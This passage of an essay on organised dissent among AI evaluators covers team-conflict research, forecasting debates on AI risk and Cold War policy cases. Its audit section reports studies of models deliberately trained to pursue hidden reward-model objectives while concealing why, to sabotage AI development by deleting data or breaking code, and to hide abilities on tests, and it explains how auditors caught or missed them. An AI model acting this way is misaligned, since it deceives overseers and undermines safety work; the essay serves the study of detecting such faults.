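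| De Wit | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.38 |

If conflict and performance are both normally distributed, a correlation of −0.09 means that about 47 per cent of teams with above-average task conflict perform above average, compared with 53 per cent of other teams. For status conflict, the figures are 38 and 62 per cent. Task conflict (arguments about the work) is therefore a much smaller concern than status conflict (struggles over rank).

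The advantage for top management did not reappear in the larger analysis. Yuan and colleagues also found that task conflict had no significant positive relation to any measure of performance, including decision quality. But they estimate that the true correlation ranges from −0.48 to 0.30 in the middle 80 per cent of settings, so some teams probably do benefit.

These correlations do not show that conflict causes poor work. De Dreu and Weingart acknowledge that a failing team has more to argue about and more reason to look for someone to blame. The link was also stronger when teams rated their own performance, and people who dislike the arguments in their team may think less of its work. Results were more favourable when researchers asked about debates and discussions than when they asked about conflict and disagreement. A team that disagrees often but settles matters calmly may report little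 "conflict", and the surveys would then miss the kind of dissent that helped the students.

### How arguments about method become personal

Both earlier meta-analyses found that task conflict did more harm when it occurred alongside relationship conflict. In De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 in studies where the two types of conflict were weakly related and −0.35 in studies where they were strongly related. Across all the studies, the correlation between the two types was 0.54, so members of teams that argued about their work often disliked each other too.

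People can take a challenge to their opinion as a judgment of their ability. When the examiner of internals discards 200 of Heron's 300 audits, she is making a claim about evidence, but the behaviour auditor who spent two months building them may take this to mean that he is bad at his job. He may then look for a motive behind her objection and respond to that instead of her point about the test signal.

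Trust affects how likely this is. De Dreu and Weingart cite a study by Simons and Peterson in which task and relationship conflict were closely linked in teams with low trust, but only weakly linked in teams with high trust. Yet task conflict and trust are negatively correlated (−0.45 in de Wit's analysis). If each affects the other, arguments can reduce trust, and low trust can make the next argument more personal.

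Long-lived camps could make this worse. Their members build careers on one kind of evidence, so their prospects suffer if their method loses influence. They also compete for budgets, computing power and early access to each model. Disputes over these resources are process conflicts, and a dispute over whose evidence should count most is close to a status conflict. These two types had the most negative correlations in the latest meta-analysis. In a preliminary check of studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues also found that the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time.

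Camps may cause less trouble than these figures suggest. The meta-analyses cover conflict within teams, while camps could work apart and meet only before a decision, which would give them fewer occasions to irritate one another. People may also get better at arguing with practice, as the managers in Schweiger and colleagues' experiment did. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict was less harmful in samples where it was common, which gives this idea some support, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for other differences between the studies.

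The custodian can remove some of the causes in advance. If a written rule gives each camp the same number of days with Heron, nobody has to fight for access in the week before the meeting. Moving staff between camps every year or two might also help them stop seeing a rival method as a threat, although the company would lose some specialist skill and perhaps some independence.

Pay is harder to fix. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which task conflict had good effects when team members saw their goals as cooperative. A company that rewards the product team for launching on time and the capability testers for finding dangers gives them opposing goals and good reason to suspect each other's motives. Paying both for accurate predictions about released models would give them a common goal, but predictions about rare disasters would take too long to score for annual bonuses.

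## Blind audits of AI models with planted faults

A company that releases an AI model may never learn whether its evaluators were right about it. In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it, so the researchers can check the auditors' findings. Some audits also include harmless models, so that auditors who report a fault in every model score badly.

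The organisers of a blind audit know which faults they planted, so they can count each method's successes and false alarms. They can also count the faults that two methods both miss, and a company needs that number before it pays for a second team. Experiments in which students choose a pilot can show how groups use information, but a blind audit tests evaluators on their own work.

### A hidden objective

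Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an influential audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a program that scores responses in place of human raters. The planted objective was to get high scores from this program, even where those scores depart from what people want.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the fault was planted. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were trivial, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed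 that the model favored chocolate in recipes had therefore found a symptom of the fault but not its cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the successes to inspecting those patterns. But four teams and one faulty model are too few to rank methods, since the members' skill may matter more than their tools. The same people also cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer.

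AI agents can repeat the audit as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals succeeded 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had also used this audit to develop the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

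How much a method adds depends on what else the auditors have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Agents using it could find the objective without seeing any training data. But when agents could search the early training documents, which included the fake study, searching alone worked well and the tool added nothing.

The tool also did little to increase the number of odd habits that agents found. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found roughly the opposite with an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned. With the add-on, a replica of the 2025 model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. The two tools might complement each other, though nobody has tried both on the same copy of the model.

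### Three open saboteurs

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build later ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would detect such a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade the audit, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman then had two hours to judge the five models.

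He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent and the chance for each harmless model below 50 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but far from enough to establish a detection rate. A figure below 50 per cent also does little to clear a model, since a company told that a model had a 40 per cent chance of being a saboteur would be unlikely to release it without more tests. Treutlein and colleagues say that a real audit would have followed up the warning signs in the harmless models.

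On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall report omitted it, and the models' average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

An average can hide sabotage. In an invented example, 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 3, so the average is 3.03. Averaging works well for combining several rough estimates of one quantity, but not when one clear example should settle the question.

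Bowman worked from the automated auditor's transcripts, so the two were not rival camps. The result supports having someone reread the evidence more than it supports giving a second camp its own budget. The automated auditor would also have caught all three models if it had compared them with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than any of the five models.

### A correct warning that the auditors discounted

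A blind audit led by the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to a conflict between methods. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of three or four people to find models that hid their abilities during tests. Two of the five models did so. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without retraining them, then 80 more in which they could retrain them. They gave these overall chances that each model was hiding something:

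| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding ability | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hiding ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They also trained probes to detect deception from the models' internals, and these gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

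The auditors had reason to doubt the probes, which also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. Nobody could be sure what the probes were detecting. On Oak, the probe failed the auditors' own checks, and they were right to ignore it.

A separate team with a guaranteed hearing might have kept the warning about Cedar from being dropped. But blocking a release on a warning from either method would have stopped all five models, because the transcripts and prompts had already cast suspicion on the other four. The decision-maker would have needed to know that the probe was more reliable on Cedar than on Baobab. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that examining which words triggered the probes more closely could have given the auditors more confidence in some of the probes.

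The second phase helped because it produced new evidence. The auditors trained each model they had time for on one correct answer and checked whether its scores jumped. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests. Baobab's also rose by 10 percentage points on one test, so the auditors kept suspecting it. They missed Oak because it hid its ability only on the hacking tests, and they ran out of time before trying the method on those. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their stated confidence is a poor guide to their calibration, because the rules required them to put at least 90 per cent on a guilty model to win and they probably exaggerated.

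### Whether different tools find different faults

AuditBench allows comparisons on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four versions each, making 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. Some of the results were:

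| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper AI writes many openings of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri, the automated behaviour auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

An extra tool could make the investigator perform worse. With Petri's summaries, it tested the model directly about a third as often and followed whatever leads the summaries suggested. Even when the summaries explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm during conversations, the investigator mistook it for flattery.

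Some methods clearly overlapped. With chat alone, the investigator found the fault in 1 of 16 runs on one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. This rose to 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with another tool for reading internals, and 15 with each of two of the tools that use a helper AI. By contrast, no tool for examining internals helped expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

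A team may not need to mix methods even when each is better at finding different faults. Compared with chat alone, Petri's summaries raised detection of a model's excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered detection of a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. If the runs are independent, one run of each kind would have an average detection rate of 85.5 per cent across the two faults, compared with 72.8 per cent for two runs with chat alone and 84.6 per cent for two with Petri. Mixing protects a company that doesn't know which method is better, but here it barely beats using the better one twice. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which AuditBench can hardly measure because every model has a planted fault.

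The rankings are not stable enough to decide which camps to fund. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty tool, the worst in the table above. On half of the AuditBench models, the new version found 83 to 91 per cent of the faults, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. A company that had closed its internals team because of the first result would have mistaken a poor tool for a poor method. *Pando* (2026) is a more lasting guide to when such a team is useful. When models explained their decisions truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as any method of examining internals. Some internal methods did better than questioning only when the explanations were missing or false.

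### Planted and natural faults

A method that finds planted faults may not find those that arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same harmless quirks into small models in several ways, adjusting the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How easily tools found a quirk still depended strongly on how it was planted. The tools often did worse when the quirk was worked into the developer's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault arises. This suggests that many audits overstate what the tools can do.

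Other flaws can make a planted fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault often damages a model's general abilities, and that one common tool for reading a model's internals worked less well on the more damaged models. In a check announced in advance, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. An auditor who misses a fault that rarely appears may have done nothing wrong. Until researchers have a set of natural faults for comparison, scores from these audits are better for comparing methods on the same models than for estimating how many real dangers a company would catch.

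### Testing argument against pooling

None of these studies compared teams that argue with teams whose findings someone simply combines. The agents that reached 42 per cent pooled their findings, and the British auditors worked as one team. A direct test could run as follows:

1. Researchers prepare 60 models, half with varied planted faults and half harmless, and give both halves similar odd habits.
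2. Specialists in behaviour, internals and capability testing each investigate every model separately and write a file of evidence.
3. For each model, new panels of three specialists receive one file each. Every member privately records the chance that the model is faulty, and the average of the three is the pooled judgment.
4. All panel members then read all three files. At random, some panels revise their estimates alone, others argue before a decision-maker, and the rest talk until they agree on a number.
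5. In the panels that do not argue, a decision-maker reads the same files and the revised estimates. Comparing these decisions with those made after an argument isolates the effect of arguing.

The experiment takes much less work if it reuses the files. Suppose pooling classifies 70 per cent of models correctly and argument 80 per cent. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 judgments per arrangement, and more if errors in judging the same model tend to be correlated. The first phase of the British audit took 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 per model. At that rate, a fresh audit for every judgment would take about 9,300 person-hours per arrangement. Panels of three that spend two hours on existing files would need about 1,700, plus the time to prepare the files once.

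Fixed files would also prevent panels from running new tests, and argument may lead people to run better ones. In the British audit, a new test exposed Cedar after the existing evidence had misled the auditors. A smaller second experiment could therefore let each panel order one more test before its final judgment, and compare how often tests chosen after an argument reveal the fault with how often the other panels' tests do.

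## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

People who disagree about an AI model can run an adversarial collaboration, a joint study whose result could prove one of them wrong. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman took part in several himself, including a 1998 paper on regret with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, whose title describes it as "a debate and partial resolution".

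In dialectical inquiry, two sides mostly argue over evidence they already have, whereas adversarial collaborators go and collect more. If Heron's behaviour auditor and examiner of internals tried it, they would proceed roughly like this:

1. They write down what they dispute, which is whether 300 clean audits show that Heron rarely sabotages anything.
2. They agree on a test that both consider fair, such as repeating the audits with the test signal suppressed.
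3. Each predicts the result in writing and says what would change their mind. The auditor might predict at most 2 acts of sabotage in 300 audits, and the examiner at least 10.
4. A neutral arbiter settles arguments about the design and keeps the work moving.
5. They publish the result together, whoever it favours, and list whatever they still dispute.

The written predictions make a result harder to explain away. If the result is 6 acts of sabotage, both the auditor and the examiner have to admit they were wrong. If they had not written down their predictions, the auditor could call 6 a low number and the examiner could call it a high one.

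Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked researchers how their adversarial collaborations had gone and heard from 29 people in 13 projects. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. Yet most thought the work was better than their usual papers, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. The sample is skewed towards favourable answers because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

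The arbiters in that survey did much of what George wanted from a custodian. They paused heated meetings and sometimes negotiated with each side in separate emails. One chose to analyse the data before learning which experimental condition was which.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The largest attempt to apply the method to AI risk grew out of a forecasting tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood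 the case for worry.

The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. It chose both groups partly for their ability to explain their views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

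They all forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

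After two months, the most worried sceptic was still slightly less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. Even the drop from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without talking to the other side, so nobody can say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

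### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the long run, or they differed about how the world works in general.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group considered AI alignment an unsolved technical problem. But when the Forecasting Research Institute announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the argument the concerned group had listed first, that human survival requires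 many things to go right. This mirrors the sceptics' own favourite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Listing someone's arguments is also a fairly weak test of understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Long-term expectations explain much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned), but they disagreed about what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics put the chance of something terrible happening in the next thousand years, counting outcomes such as a halving of the population, at 30 per cent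 and the concerned put it at 40, a much smaller gap than the more than hundredfold difference on the earlier question.

The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more. Another reader on the forum suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because there are no historical examples, so the difference may not be one of temperament. That is a fair point, but it does not make the theory any more reliable.

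### How to score a crux

The remaining explanation is that the two groups expect different things over the next few years, and it is the one evaluators could do most about. If the groups disagreed only about what AI would be able to do by 2030, they could wait and see. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if it happened.

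Rosenberg and colleagues computed two scores from the responses. The value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast, accounting for both the size and the likelihood of the change. The value of discrimination measures how much closer together or further apart the answer would move two people's forecasts on average.

One of the best questions on the second measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report works through the pair whose score was the median of all 121 possible pairs, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

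| | Catastrophe forecast now | Chance of the METR finding | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR makes the finding, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. If it does not, the gap shrinks to 19.2. Averaging their odds for the finding gives it a chance of about 22 per cent, so the arithmetic average of the two gaps, weighted by their chances, is about 21.7 points. The report, which scores cruxes on a logarithmic scale, gives an expected gap of 21.5, roughly 5 per cent less than at the start.

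A consistent forecaster cannot expect the gap to narrow by much more than five per cent. Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the 31.5 per cent probability she gives the finding, average out to her current forecast of 22.9 per cent. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if that probability is right, and falls to about 20.9 if Blake's 15 per cent is right. All of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that Yael overestimates how soon the danger will become apparent. The institute made a similar point when it released the report, saying that if one question could reliably bring two people closer together, they would probably disagree less already.

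Among questions ending in 2030, the one with the highest value of information for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned from leading alignment researchers becoming less worried. If at least three of five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not move. This could be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence. It could also mean that people in each group are reluctant to change their minds before their peers do. Apart from these questions about peers, the two groups' top five cruxes did not overlap, so research that settled one side's doubts would often not change the other side's view.

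### The forecasts since 2023

Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030. The best data on accuracy so far come from the 2022 tournament, which included the sceptics but not most of the concerned participants. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

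This looks like a modest win for the worried side. But both groups overestimated green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect technology in general to move fast, which happened to be right about AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no significant relation to their view of long-term risk. The scores are therefore no guide to whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

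Superforecasters have raised their ratings of AI's importance without any organised debate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. They give a median date of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts, for AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

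*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the next survey. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The published summary gives no superforecaster figure for this second question. The experts were a broad panel that included economists and industry leaders, not a group chosen for being worried. The old gap on near-term questions has therefore closed or even reversed, but it is unknown whether the gap on extinction has closed.

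Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance of AI solving one of these problems that year.

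### A test of two theories of consciousness

In neuroscience, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness did get a joint test, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in tightly connected networks at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Both sides agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

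Both theories passed some tests and failed others. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, but this burst was mostly absent. The front of the brain also carried less information about what people saw than the theory implied. Supporters of each theory stood by it and questioned whether the failed predictions had tested its core claims.

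The method encourages that reply. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a different collaboration between consciousness researchers, explains why. Each side must make a prediction about every experiment, including those designed mainly to test a rival theory. To do so, it may have to add assumptions from outside its own theory, which leave it with little confidence in the prediction. Researchers looking for a test on which every side can make a prediction may also settle on one that matters little to any of the theories.

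The METR question has a milder form of this problem. One sceptic, under the alias James, explained in advance why a positive finding need not point to disaster. For example, the models might only barely have the abilities, and the discovery might lead people to strengthen their safeguards. He may well be right, but a crux this open to interpretation will not settle an argument in 2030.

### Failed debate or useful list

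In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) report that twenty-two capable people spent up to 100 hours each on one question, learned each other's arguments and ended with almost the same beliefs they started with. They present the work as a study of the method's limits. The result is a serious reason to doubt that a few good meetings will bring Heron's camps to agreement in belief.

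The project chose people who disagreed strongly and gave them a question whose answer nobody can check before 2100, so it isn't surprising that they didn't converge. They produced a list of dated events and recorded how far each event would move their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, if METR made its finding. The list is useful even if nobody changes their mind while writing it, because funders and governments can use it to decide which evidence to collect.

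I think the second reading is better for evaluators, whose disputes are often much narrower. The auditor and the examiner could suppress Heron's test signal and have an answer within weeks. The two forecasters, one relying on past data and the other on theory, are more like Blake and Yael, and a company should not delay a launch decision in the hope that they will agree.

A list of tests still changes nothing unless someone has promised to act on the results. The 2023 project organised a disagreement, but no decision depended on the outcome. Heron's company could commit in writing, before the repeated audits, to restrict the model to vetted customers if they find 10 or more acts of sabotage. It would also need to specify what it will do if they find fewer, such as 6.

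Better lists may soon be easy to make. The 2023 participants never said how they would react if several surprising events happened together, because there were too many combinations to ask about. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and could work through thousands of such combinations. But when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which every crux depends on.

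Some decisions can be made without finding a crux. One sceptic in the 2023 project saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die. The sceptic wrote that both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

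## Historical cases of organised dissent

Governments have organised dissent over wars, weapons and nuclear reactors. Unlike the 2023 forecasting project, these cases involved decisions that somebody had to make, and later events sometimes showed who had been right.

### Eisenhower's three teams

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 after a campaign in which his party had promised to roll back Soviet power rather than merely contain it. That summer he ordered Project Solarium, in which three teams worked for about five weeks at the National War College in Washington. Team A, led by the diplomat George Kennan, argued for continuing to contain the Soviet Union. Team B wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Soviet forces crossed it. Team C wanted to push Soviet power back by political, covert and military means.

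Each Solarium team had to make the best possible case for its course. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Advise the President* (2025) describes how Eisenhower outlined the procedure, helped define the options and recommended members. Papers published by the State Department show that he told officials to supply the "highest quality personnel" and made them pay the teams' expenses. According to the attached notes on membership, Team A needed people with an intimate knowledge of past American and Soviet policy, so some members may have argued for a course they did not prefer. In that respect Solarium was closer to dialectical inquiry than to George's multiple advocacy, though it had three plans instead of two.

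On 16 July the teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and the National Security Council. Robert Cutler, later George's model for the custodian, wrote the memorandum of the meeting that the State Department later published. It records Eisenhower's remark that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one". The council then told its staff to summarise the three cases in consultation with the teams. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* shows that team representatives approved the summaries before the council discussed them again on 30 July. Requiring the teams' approval made it harder for the staff to weaken an option they disliked.

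The resulting policy, NSC 162/2, appeared in October. It kept containment, relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation and rejected rolling back Soviet power by force. Hudson notes in *Solarium at 70* that many scholars see it as the core of Eisenhower's defence policy. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Project Solarium* (2025) recommends the exercise to modern governments because it forced hard choices between coherent options.

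Solarium deserves much of this praise as a way of preparing a decision. The teams worked full time, had equal hearings and spoke directly to Eisenhower, who would make the decision. It is less clear that they changed his mind. He had already shown little interest in rollback by force, so the exercise may have done more to win over his officials than to inform him. That would still be useful, since they had to carry out the policy.

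The outcome is also hard to judge. The general war that Eisenhower feared never came, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, broadly as Kennan had hoped. But the National Park Service records that the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by the time Eisenhower left office. The teams could argue only within the options he had helped to define, and none was assigned to argue for a smaller arsenal or for a settlement with the men who had just replaced Stalin.

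### George Ball, the official doubter

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, opposed escalation in Vietnam before the United States had sent combat troops there. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind the policy. He doubted that bombing would force North Vietnam to give in, and he warned that Washington might be unable to control the war once it escalated. He gave the memorandum to the secretaries of state and defence and to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. By Ball's account, President Johnson did not read it until the following February.

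Johnson heard Ball in person in July 1965, when he was deciding whether to send many more troops. Ball told him that the United States could not win and should accept the consequences of withdrawing. Johnson instead raised the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000, and by 1969 there were more than 500,000. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, which North Vietnam won in 1975. Ball was right on the main question of whether the United States could win. He had also feared that China would enter the war as it had in Korea, but China did not send an army to fight in the South.

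James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House, explained why Ball's clear warning had so little effect. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he called the process the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as the house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, the others could feel that they had given the case for peace a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. Bill Moyers, a later doubter on Johnson's staff, had a similar role, and Johnson is said to have greeted him at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

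Ball meant what he said, but his official role reduced his influence, as it did for the assigned critic in Nemeth's experiment who believed her own arguments. His colleagues could predict what he would say, so they had less reason to think about it.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". An official who objects too often may lose influence, so he stays silent to preserve it for a more important argument later. He can repeat this reasoning at every meeting and never object. An evaluator who lets Heron pass to be heard about its successor would be reasoning the same way.

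Betts (1983), in *Misadventure Revisited*, offers another explanation for Ball's failure, drawing on a book he wrote with Leslie Gelb, subtitled *The System Worked*. Gelb and Betts argued that presidents heard the main options and knew the odds were poor, but thought losing Vietnam would be worse than continuing a war they might not win. On this view, a fairer debate would have changed little, because Ball and Johnson disagreed about how bad defeat would be. Thomson acknowledged that the war might have escalated faster without Ball, and both his account and Ball's are the recollections of men who had opposed the policy. But even if Gelb and Betts are right, Ball's role did harm by letting his colleagues believe they had tested their assumptions when they had only listened to someone else question them.

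### Team B and the Soviet threat

In the mid-1970s, critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced the argument to the steady growth of Soviet strategic weapons and to disagreement among American agencies about what that growth meant. The president's board of outside advisers asked for an experiment in competitive analysis, and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Outside experts would write a rival estimate using the same secret evidence as the government's analysts, known as Team A. There were three outside panels, and the one that studied Soviet aims became famous as Team B.

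Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists the retired general Daniel Graham and the young official Paul Wolfowitz among those present, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran of Cold War policy. These men were mostly hardliners, as Bush's experiment required. The team wrote in its own report that its organisers had deliberately chosen people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held.

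Team B complained that Team A counted weapons but neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and believed, assumed that those leaders thought like Americans, and looked at each weapons programme in isolation. These complaints about method were reasonable, because a count of missiles does not show what their owners intend. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which includes part of Team B's report, argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the report described.

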